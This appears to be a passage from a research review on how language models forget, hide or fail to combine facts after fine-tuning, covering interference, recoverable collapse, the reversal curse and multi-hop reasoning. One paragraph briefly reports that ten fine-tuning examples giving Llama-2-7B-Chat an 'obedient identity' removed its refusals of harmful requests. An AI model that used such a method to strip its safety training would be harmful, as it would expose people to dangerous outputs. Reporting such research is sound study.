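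Model editing methods insert a fact by calculating a change to one or a few layers, and popular ones ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of edits. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this damage follows a formula much like the one above, in which the disturbance to an old fact is a sum of changes in value, each multiplied by an overlap of keys. The overlap is measured after "whitening", a rescaling that gives little weight to directions in which all keys are alike, and the disturbance is zero if the whitened keys are at right angles. Two keys can therefore have a high cosine similarity but little overlap after whitening, if they are similar only because every key in that layer points roughly the same way. The result applies to fine-tuning only by analogy, since these editing methods build the rescaling into their updates and ordinary training does not.

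### When the model is nearly full

The invented places are a weak test of the capacity hypothesis because they take up little room. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite earlier estimates that a transformer can store 2–4 bits per weight. At 2 bits, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model could hold 3 billion bits. An eight-character identifier contains 32 bits and a choice among about 200 countries fewer than 8, so a million such facts need at most 40 million bits, or a little over 1% of the model's capacity. Running out of room cannot explain why the model lost 39 points after learning names and 4 after learning identifiers. But if the model is already full, even 1% has to displace something, which could explain part of the small loss from identifiers.

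Marek and colleagues studied models much closer to their limit. They pretrained two models with six million weights, one on 20 tokens of text per weight and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To protect the models' English, they penalised changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could not do both, and a stronger penalty preserved more of its English but left it worse at Spanish. They also pretrained models of different sizes until all of them predicted text equally well, and the larger ones forgot less.

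This is good evidence that spare capacity matters, at least for small models. Most of the models had at most 46 million weights, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and training rather than measuring how much information the weights held. They also tested whole languages and subject areas instead of individual facts. Many models in use were trained on a lot of text for their size, up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so limited capacity may matter for them too.

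A memory that holds many facts has to accept some overlap among its keys, and that overlap causes interference. Nichani and colleagues prove that a square matrix with a million weights, which takes keys of 1,000 numbers each, can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its weight count if the keys point in random directions. If the keys had to be exactly at right angles, it could store only 1,000.

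Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, turn this into a measure of how much capacity each stored item has to itself. For vectors of length one, an item's share is 1 / (1 + the sum of its squared overlaps with all other items), so an item at right angles to everything else has a share of 1. In the earlier illustration, an old key would have a share of 1/50 if it overlapped each of the 100 new keys by 0.7, and 1/2 if the overlap were 0.1. Masip and colleagues worked with a toy model and an image classifier, so they have not tested the measure on facts in a language model.

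Hu and colleagues examined language models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and found overlapping keys in every layer. The keys for most pairs of facts barely overlapped, but a few pairs overlapped strongly. In larger models the keys were closer to perpendicular, which may partly explain why larger models forget less.

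## The case that facts survive but become harder to reach

In the Milan example, the model still stores the old answer, but the new one outscores it. If much of the forgetting that researchers measure happens this way, it should be possible to recover the old answers without training the model on them again.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting in networks that learn one task after another. In shallow forgetting, the network's outputs get worse. In deep forgetting, its internal features get worse too, so even a linear probe does badly at the old task. Several groups have found a consistent gap between the two.

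### Changing the prompt

In an influential 2024 paper, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning biases a model toward using its newest abilities but leaves the older ones in place. If so, a prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring an old ability back, and they found that it could.

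Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tested a similar idea on models with up to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on a series of tasks and then retested it on the earlier ones. One earlier task was to determine whether one sentence follows from another. After further training, a model answered such a question with "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task. It had apparently failed to identify the task.

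For each task, Sun and colleagues took 100 questions that the model used to get right but now got wrong. For each question, they searched for a string of meaningless tokens that would restore the right answer when added to the instruction. They succeeded for more than 90% of the questions.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search used the right answer. It adjusted each string until the model was likely to produce either that answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation. When a task has only a few possible labels, a string tuned to one question may steer the model to the right label even if the model can no longer do the task. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the task would show how much the search contributes.

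A similar doubt applies to *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which attached a small correcting network to fine-tuned models without changing their weights. The corrected models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general benchmarks. But the correcting network was trained on labelled examples of general tasks, so it may have supplied some of the ability it seemed to recover.

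Sometimes a lost ability returns without any attempt to restore it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on one task after another. Its score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of the original level after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes which task functions a model activates and overwrites few of them.

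But a skill can also improve because later tasks happen to exercise it. Facts allow a cleaner test, because training on a new person's biography doesn't teach the model where someone else was born.

### Training on other old facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

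To test whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues saved copies of the model at many points in training. They then trained each copy for a single pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A copy that had lost the tested facts should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. Without this extra training, the model never got back above about 20%. If anything, the scoring understates the contrast, because the retrained copies had to get the whole answer right, while the model without extra training needed only the first token.

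This is strong evidence that most of the facts had survived, although the treatment, while short, used a great deal of old data. The paper's more famous recovery used only ten examples and concerned safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a test set. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity lowered its safety score to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. This shows how easily a general behaviour can be switched off and on, but it is weak evidence about individual facts.

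Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, as if undoing that training. The lower layers mattered most. Freezing the bottom seven, and stopping once the model had learned the new questions, left accuracy on the old ones at 44% instead of 11%.

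It is not obvious what alignment the model could have lost, though. The old and new questions had the same format and asked about the same six details, so fine-tuning was still training the model on the task it had supposedly lost the ability to do.

### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues have a more specific explanation of how facts can disappear and return. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each kind of detail, such as birthplace or employer, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for group A and the other for group B. Once the model knew all the facts, they fine-tuned it only on 500 new people.

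When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When they came only from group B's half, recall of group A dropped sharply, while recall of group B mostly held. In a model with feed-forward layers, accuracy on group A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and then declined to 75%. In a version with only attention layers, it fell as low as 12%.

At its low point, the attention-only model got just 12% of group A's facts right, but the correct answer ranked first among the answers in group A's half for 86% of those facts. When the model was wrong, it usually gave one of the new people's answers and rarely another of group A's.

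An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Boston and Denver belong to group A's half and Miami to the other.

| | Boston | Denver | Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's birthplace, before | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben's birthplace, before | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Anna's birthplace, after | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben's birthplace, after | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Fine-tuning has added 4 to Miami's score for everyone, so the model now outputs "Miami" for both people. But it still distinguishes Anna from Ben, and subtracting 4 from every Miami score would restore both original answers.

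Palit and colleagues performed this subtraction on their trained models. For each kind of detail, they calculated the average change in the scores of group A's facts since fine-tuning began, and subtracted it from those scores. In the model with feed-forward layers, accuracy at the low point rose from 53% to 99%.

### Why all the old facts move together

To see where a common shift comes from, Palit and colleagues analysed a much simpler network, an associative memory with two weight matrices. They built each fact's key from a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

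k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the shared vector, e is a random vector specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys overlap. If α is 0.5, any two keys overlap by about 0.5. Real facts plausibly share structure this way, because questions about a birthplace all have similar wording.

A training step on a new fact moves the activations for an old one in proportion to the overlap of their keys, as in the earlier account of interference. That account assumed that the pushes from many new facts mostly cancel. Here they have something in common, because at first the model spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers while the right answers all lie in one. Every new fact therefore pushes toward that half, and the pushes add up:

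movement of each old fact's activations ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

The error is the direction that would make the new answers less likely, and the minus sign means that training moves the activations the opposite way. The activations for the old facts all move together because nothing in the formula is specific to any one of those facts.

This also explains why the collapse comes before the model has learned much. The shared part of the errors affects every fact with a weight of α, while the error on a single new fact affects that fact with a weight of one divided by the number of new facts. In the simulations, with 128 new facts and α at 0.5, the shared part has 64 times the weight.

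### Why the shift retreats

The recovery depends on normalisation, which every transformer uses to rescale a layer's activations to a standard size. Suppose the part of the activations specific to one fact has length 3, and the shared shift grows from 0 to 4 at right angles to it, making the total length 5. After rescaling to a fixed length, the specific part is three-fifths of its former size, so a larger shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another.

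Early in training, this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Later those parts come to point to the right answers, and drowning them out does harm. Training then shrinks the shift, and since old and new facts share it, the old ones become readable again. Palit and colleagues derive an equation for the length of the shift, s:

rate of change of s = c (σ g_shared − s g_own)

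Here σ is the length of the fact-specific part and c is a positive factor. The terms g_shared and g_own measure how much each part favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current guesses. At first g_own is negative, so the shift grows. g_shared soon falls close to zero, because the shared direction narrows the answers only to the correct half. When g_own turns positive, the shift shrinks.

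Removing any one ingredient from the simple network changed the outcome as this account predicts. With little shared structure in the keys, or with new answers from both halves, only gradual forgetting remained. Without normalisation, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The timing in the transformer also fits. With 500 new people, the attention-only model reached its low point anywhere between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but it always had 36–44% of the new facts right by then. With 125 new people, the collapse was shallower and lasted until the model had learned 89% of the new facts.

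Palit and colleagues suggest that this shift could be one form of the lost alignment in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but the two results don't fully match. Zheng and colleagues drew the answers for old and new people from the same lists, and when Palit and colleagues did the same, they saw only a slow decline. Some other common change may have caused the collapse in the earlier experiment.

### The part that does not come back

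Besides the shared shift, each old fact drifts in its own direction. This drift comes from chance overlaps between the old fact's key and particular new keys, the interference described earlier, and nothing in the learning process corrects it. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the closest key to the old one twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

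Two interventions on the simple network separate this erosion from the collapse. In the first, the researchers blocked every weight change along the shared direction throughout training. This prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, no better than the 51% without the block. In the second, they mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training data. This raised the lowest accuracy on the remaining old facts from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Training on a few old facts can limit a shift that affects all of them, but it does little to prevent changes specific to the others.

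The first result shows that preventing the reversible collapse had no long-term benefit for the facts in this network, so the most dramatic part of the curve isn't necessarily the most important. The slow erosion is more likely to be real loss, because it changes what distinguishes each fact from the rest.

### The test on a pretrained model

In those experiments, Palit and colleagues designed the data to produce the effect. They also tried OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had learned from ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts about real subjects, of which the model recalled 87% at the start, and fine-tuned it on either of two sets of new facts:

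- invented people, with employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages assigned at random from real ones;
- 1,415 facts about real products and their manufacturers that the model did not already know.

No new answer began with the same token as the answer to a tracked old fact.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% in both cases, although the training data contained none of them. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked the right answer above other possible answers for 47 of the 54 facts it missed. Only words that were not answers ranked higher, and training on statements of facts made those words less likely. All the early gains were among these 47 facts, so fine-tuning can also make facts easier to reach.

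Then recall dropped. With the invented people, it collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then gradually declined. With the real products, it declined and never recovered.

Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information a subject's name carries about the answer. An invented person's name carries none about their employer, so the shared shift stops helping once the model has moved toward the right group of answers. A car's name carries some information about its maker, so the shift keeps helping the model choose among manufacturers, and training never removes it. If this is right, the regularities that help a model generalise to new facts may also keep old ones hard to reach.

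The researchers edited the weights to test whether such a shift was hiding the old facts. For each of 112 weight matrices, they took the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its top direction, the strongest pattern in that change. It accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size. The table gives accuracy for the smaller set of 250 invented people and for the real products.

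| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

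Removing the top direction restored most of the missing old facts, including those that further training on real products had never brought back. Removing a random direction had no effect. Without any removal, the model trained on invented people recovered only modestly. At step 400, it was still 49 points below its starting level and recalled fewer old facts than the model trained on real products, which had not recovered at all.

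The model also lost many of the new facts after the edit, so the edit might only have undone some of the training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing edited models with unedited ones from earlier in training that knew as many new facts. When both knew 34% of the new facts about real products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one recalled 73%. No stopping point in ordinary training gave the same combination.

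A stronger objection is that computing the edit requires the original weights, so the edit could restore something that training had removed. Still, one direction per matrix seems unlikely to hold the separate answers to hundreds of facts, and a shift common to all of them is a more natural explanation. The random control is also easy to beat, because removing a random direction barely affects anything the model uses. Removing the update's second-strongest direction would be a tougher comparison.

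The researchers note that their simple network is deliberately extreme and that normalisation probably causes a weaker recovery on real data. They tested only one pretrained model. The invented people and the real products also differed in other ways, so the explanation for why only one set allowed a recovery is tentative.

### Whether a trace amounts to knowing

Some forgotten facts leave a trace even when nobody has managed to restore the answers. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. Most of the facts contradicted common knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the researchers trained a LoRA update and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

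After training the model on the last fact, the researchers asked it new questions about the earlier ones. Some questions tested direct recall, and others required the model to use the fact, such as by working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. In the runs that taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model answered only 1% of these questions correctly, though this figure depended heavily on the choice of training examples.

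The researchers also measured the log-probability the model gave to a standard statement of each fact. Three runs with repeated statements produced 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned. In these cases, the statement still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained, relative to the original model, just after the fact was taught.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a statement can keep 69% of its gain and still become much less likely. Suppose training raises its probability from 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 1,000, a gain of ten powers of ten. If 69% of that gain remains, the probability is about 1 in 1.3 million. That is about 8 million times as likely as in the original model, but more than 1,000 times less likely than just after the model learned it.

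The trace may also reflect something other than the fact itself. Later rounds trained the model on more short statements of odd, invented facts, which could make any statement of this kind more likely. The model could also have become familiar with the name "Zorvathine" without retaining anything about its melting point. Comparing the true statement with a false one that differs only in the answer would help separate these possibilities. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since it rests on one statement per fact and they did not show that the lost facts were recoverable. They also found signs of wider damage. In the runs with varied examples, the model's score on a mixed set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%.

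Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for familiarity in a modern version of the savings test, which measures how long relearning takes. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same invented facts in three ways. In the first, the model learned the right answer for a subject. In the second, it saw the subject and the answer just as often, but never together. In the third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the models then trained on the same stream of other facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones.

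When Zhou retrained the models on the right answers, the models that had learned those answers before improved faster. In the early steps, their odds of giving the right answer rose by about 19% more, on average, than those of models that had seen the subject and answer only separately. Models that had learned a wrong answer had no such advantage. The benefit therefore came from having learned the association, not merely from familiar names or practice with the question.

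Zhou estimates that relearning a fact takes about 18% fewer updates than learning it from scratch. Even this saving may not apply to completely forgotten facts, because the models that had learned the right answers still favoured them slightly more before retraining began. Adjusting for this difference did not remove the saving.

A saving of that size suggests that part of the association survived, which is far less than the whole fact being intact but out of reach. The recovery experiment by Zheng and colleagues is stronger evidence that whole facts survive, because training on facts about other people brought back complete answers that the model could not have inferred. A likelihood trace like the one O'Neill and colleagues measured makes complete erasure unlikely, but it is weaker evidence because a model could have such a trace and still be unable to tell the right answer from a wrong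 one.

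## The case that facts are hard-coded, and its limits

Erasure and loss of access cannot explain most of the wrong answers in the Gene Ontology experiment, because the model got nearly all the held-out pairs wrong before any fine-tuning. The third explanation, that each pair is hard-coded, can explain them, because learning some pairs would not help the model work out the others.

The clearest statement of this view is *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), which argues that a model fine-tuned on arbitrary codes has to memorise each one because the code offers no clue to the term it stands for. This claim covers only arbitrary codes, but other researchers have found that models often fail to infer even facts that follow logically from what they have learned, which would make hard-coding much more common.

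### Codes that nothing predicts

The experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi comes close to a pure case of hard-coding. Of the 379 held-out pairs that the model got wrong before training, only 22 (5.8%) became right at any point during training. Luck is an unlikely explanation for those 22. The researchers checked all 379 pairs after each of 20 passes, for a total of 7,580 checks, and a model picking at random from the Gene Ontology's roughly 39,000 terms would be right about 0.2 times.

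The gains on held-out terms came almost entirely from terms that had already left a trace in the untuned model's sampled answers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimate that pairs with such a trace became correct at 13.7 times the rate of pairs without one, though the estimate is rough because there were so few gains (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 42.6). If the model had improved by learning something about the numbering, such as that the identifiers for nucleus, cytosol and mitochondrion all begin with GO:0005, the gains should have appeared among all sorts of held-out terms.

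The timing of the held-out gains also makes them poor evidence of inference. Half of the gains had appeared by the third pass. In the parallel run on disease traits, where the model trained on every pair directly, it took an average of 2.9 passes to learn pairs with a trace and 11.4 to learn pairs without one. The held-out gains therefore appeared about as fast as the model learns facts it already partly knows.

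Hard-coding explains the missing gains well, because if pairs are stored separately, practice on one does not refresh another. It does not explain why the model lost 24 of the 43 pairs it had right at the start, or why it lost those in the training set at about a tenth of the rate of the others. Separate storage gives no reason why practice on one pair should harm another, so explaining the losses still requires some form of interference or loss of access.

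For comparison, Pericharla and colleagues also used gene symbols, which are not arbitrary because they abbreviate protein names. SOD1, for example, stands for superoxide dismutase 1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 Gene Ontology pairs and 200 gene-protein pairs, then tested it on the remaining pairs, which covered about 1,600 Gene Ontology terms and about 3,800 proteins.

| Question and answer | Trained pairs that became right | Held-out pairs that became right | Held-out pairs that became wrong |
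|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology term to identifier | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

The percentages are shares of all pairs in each group, which understates the gain for gene symbols. The model already gave the right symbol for about 74% of the held-out proteins, so the 7% that became right were more than a quarter of those it had been getting wrong.

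Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to meaning. In the model's representations, a protein's name was closer to its own symbol than to other symbols, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 against 0.48, while Gene Ontology terms were no closer to their own identifiers than to others. But gene symbols appear in biomedical articles far more often than the identifiers do. Many of the held-out pairs may have been in the pretraining data, and fine-tuning may only have made them easier to retrieve. Pericharla and colleagues themselves lean toward this explanation. Testing the model on invented proteins whose symbols follow the usual conventions would show whether it can infer a symbol from a name.

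### The reversal curse

No learner could infer an arbitrary identifier from other identifiers. It is more surprising when a model misses a fact that follows directly from one it has learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on two sets of sentences about invented people. One set put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the other put the description first. Each set held 30 facts, with 30 wordings of each.

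After training on descriptions followed by names, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of the names. After training on names followed by descriptions, it gave the right description for 50% of the names and the right name for 0% of the descriptions.

A model might infer the reversed fact and still fail to state it, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. Given a description, models trained with the name before the description assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The researchers therefore found no trace of the reversed fact, whereas some forgotten facts do leave a trace in a model's probabilities.

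"The Reversal Curse" reports that models fine-tuned on "A is B" failed to infer "B is A". Adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible, did not help, and neither did enlarging the training set from 3,000 examples to 40,000. Yet a model that has the sentence in its prompt reverses it easily, so it is capable of the inference.

An associative memory would behave this way. Training stores the film under the key "Daphne Barrington", so a question that mentions only the film presents a different key, and the layer has nothing stored under that key.

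Models trained on ordinary text show a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities Berglund and colleagues asked about, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child in only 33% of cases. The likely reason for the gap is that few texts mention the parent first. The result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 trained on.

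*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to the left-to-right order of training rather than a failure to grasp inverse relations. When the training data presented facts in both orders, forward and reversed accuracy were nearly identical.

However, such a model may simply have learned two facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide some words of a sentence and have the model restore them. When facts about invented celebrities appeared only in forward order, ordinary training left accuracy on the reversed facts near zero. A BERT model trained with hidden words reached 86.4%, and a four-billion-weight version of Gemma reached 45%, but both fell to zero if training never hid the celebrity's name. The models needed practice at producing the name from the rest of the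 sentence, which amounts to teaching the reversed fact.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the models that succeeded and found that the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its own reverse. In Gemma, the classifier could not tell this step from the step to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it mostly could not tell it from the step to another fact about the same person. The models therefore seem to store the two directions separately, although these tests could have missed a nonlinear link between them.

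### Combining facts in several steps

A model that knows who Anna's closest friend is and when that friend was born has the facts it needs to give the birthday of Anna's closest friend. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested two-step questions like this on small models that they pretrained on 100,000 invented biographies. Models that answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly got about 1% of the two-step questions right. A model six times the size did no better.

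The researchers next tried adding nine kinds of text about some of the people to the pretraining data, most of which stated two-step facts outright. On two-step questions that fine-tuning had not covered, the best mixture raised accuracy to 76% for those people, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2%, whatever the format. A model that had learned how to combine facts should have done so for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught the model associations about particular individuals.

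These models had to answer immediately. A model that first writes down the friend's name can use it in the next step, and researchers have long used this to get around the problem. The result therefore shows what the weights can combine without written steps, but it is weak evidence of what a large model can work out when it can write out its reasoning.

How a fact was taught also matters. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models the capitals of 20 invented countries and the animal each capital is famous for. One version of the training text stated the facts plainly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The other stated them indirectly. It gave the colours of several cities, including Copperton, and then the colour of Andoria's capital, so the model had to work out which city was the capital to predict the text.

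Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly after training on either version. On two-step questions, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, it scored 38.8% after the plain text and 92.5% after the indirect text. The corresponding scores on reversed questions were 52.5% and 97.5%. After the plain text, the model also gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is", which suggests that it had mainly learned which words occur together. The test was small, with only 20 chains of facts, but it counts against the idea that fine-tuned facts are always isolated.

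*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why such combinations fail. The researchers fine-tuned six models of one to eight billion weights on biomedical and academic facts that the models did not know. For example, they trained the models on the facts that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The matching two-step question was which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. The models recalled at least 97% of the trained facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of the two-step questions.

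A two-step question requires one lookup after another, and a transformer passes through its layers only once. Dai and colleagues suspected that the models did retrieve the relevant information, but in layers where the rest of the computation could not use it. To test this, they used a technique they call self-patching:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong, and record its activations in one layer at the name the question starts from.
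2. Run the same question again, and paste those activations into a different layer at the same position.
3. Let the model continue as usual, and check whether the answer is now right.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The procedure adds no information, because the model itself produced the pasted activations from the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 18% and 54%. Pasting activations from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best.

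These figures are upper limits, because choosing the best layers required knowing the right answers. Some of the gain also comes simply from disturbing the model. Patching in activations from an unrelated fact raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 12.4% to 19.4%, while the right activations raised it to 50.4%. Asking the same model to reason step by step raised accuracy to 39%, so patching was not much better than a good prompt.

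A second experiment avoids the first of these problems. Dai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulled a middle layer's activations at the name toward those of a later layer. The training data contained no two-step questions, and they did no patching during the test. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, while recall of the trained facts stayed the same.

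Dai and colleagues therefore describe the failure as a routing problem. If they are right, a model can hold both premises in a form it could use and still fail to draw the conclusion. The Gene Ontology case is different because there are no premises to combine, and no rerouting of activations could produce the missing number.

### Guesses from names and other cues

Models also answer questions about facts they have never stored. The writer Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, and a model may say so because it has read about her or because her name looks Swedish. Counting right answers does not distinguish these cases. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts that researchers had often treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on such cues,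 and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

A cue can be present without the model using it. Invented people give a cleaner test, since no model can have memorised anything about them. Saynova and colleagues collected nearly 1,900 pairs of an invented subject and an answer. In each pair, the answer matched a cue and was among GPT-2 XL's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. Some answers followed the form of the name, while others followed the wording of the question, as when a model favours "London" after "was born in", whoever the subject is.

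Guessing and recall also look different inside the model. When the model recalled a specific fact, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most, in line with the earlier work on where facts are stored. Late feed-forward layers at the last word of the prompt were critical when it relied on a cue.

Some of what looks like forgotten knowledge may therefore never have been stored. If fine-tuning led a model to associate Swedish-sounding names with Denmark, it would give wrong answers about many writers at once. A test would count these as many forgotten facts, even though only one association had changed.

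Models are capable of more sophisticated inference than guessing from cues. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for inferences that draw on training data absent from the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) found that models can infer a hidden structure from separate pieces of training data and describe it in words.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) investigates which of a model's facts can support inferences that are likely but not certain. In their example, a model's training text describes Mary as growing up in France, attending French schools and writing books in French, but never mentions her native language. The model should still assume that it is French. Every detail makes this more likely, but it does not follow with certainty, as a reversed or two-step fact would.

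### Paris is a crab, so what is Munich?

The design creates facts that can't be in any model's training data but that follow a pattern the model already has. It takes a relation the model has learned, such as the continent a place belongs to, and replaces each answer with a random label. For example, if "crab" replaces Europe and "zebra" replaces Asia, the answer for Paris is "crab" and the answer for Tokyo is "zebra".

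The researchers then fine-tune all the model's weights on the new relation for some of the places. The training sentences don't mention continents. They describe a fictional book, as in "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", so that the model learns nothing false about the real Italy. Each place appears in four wordings over 20 passes, and by the end every model has learned its training examples perfectly.

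The test is whether the model gives the right animal for places it did not train on when the prompt uses a fifth wording. If it answers "crab" for Munich, it must have drawn on something that Munich shares with Paris and Italy, because Munich's label was not in its training data. If it has only memorised a list of places and animals, it will do no better than chance. Mehri and Schütze compare only the labels that belong to the relation, so chance is 20% for a relation with five answers. They weight the answers equally so that a common one cannot dominate the score.

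They measured two properties of each original relation before fine-tuning. One was recall, the model's accuracy when asked the original question, such as which continent Paris is in. The other was how easily a linear probe could read the answer from the model's activations at the name of the place. The probe first reduces the activations h to 16 numbers:

z_k = v_k · (h − μ) / σ_k, for k = 1 to 16

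Here μ is the average of the activations over the places. The vectors v_k are the 16 directions in which the places differ most, and dividing by σ_k puts these directions on the same scale. The probe then turns the 16 numbers into a probability for each answer:

probabilities = softmax(W z + b)

The softmax function converts scores into probabilities that add up to one, and W and b are the numbers the probe learns. A relation is linearly readable if places with the same answer lie together in this 16-dimensional space, so that flat boundaries can separate Europe from Asia. The researchers scored the probe only on places left out of its training, and subtracted the score from always giving the most common answer. They did not use any of the fine-tuned model's test places to train or score the probe.

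They ran the experiment on eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion weights and on 70 relations. Besides continents, the relations included a company's headquarters city and whether a town's population is high or low. Within each model, they tested whether new labels carried over better to held-out subjects for relations that were easier to read before fine-tuning.

The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. Linear readability can therefore statistically account for about 76–85% of the variation between relations (the square of the correlation). The choice of labels hardly mattered. In one model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when the researchers replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts and events.

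### Why recall alone does not decide the matter

Models' recall of the original facts, such as that Paris and Munich are both in Europe, correlated with their success at extending the new labels to held-out places, at 0.63–0.74. But this was mostly because the relations that models recalled well also tended to be linearly readable, rather than because knowing the facts was enough.

Partial correlation separates the two by comparing relations after allowing for differences in the other measure.

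| Measure taken before fine-tuning | Correlation with success on held-out subjects | After allowing for the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87–0.92 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63–0.74 | 0.40–0.58 |

Linear readability's correlation falls little when recall is held constant. It remains 0.70–0.82 when controlling together for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large text corpus. Recall still has some predictive value of its own.

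Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support further learning in this way and "inert" if the model can only recall them. A model could recall continents perfectly by storing a separate entry for each place. Its activations for Paris and Munich would then share nothing that it could link a new label to, so it would have to learn each place's emblem separately.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies are consistent with this account. Varying the wording of each biography led the models to encode the person's details almost linearly in their activations at the person's name, and let them answer questions about new people after fine-tuning. When each biography had only one wording, the details were spread over the other words of the biography, and the fine-tuned models could not use them to answer questions.

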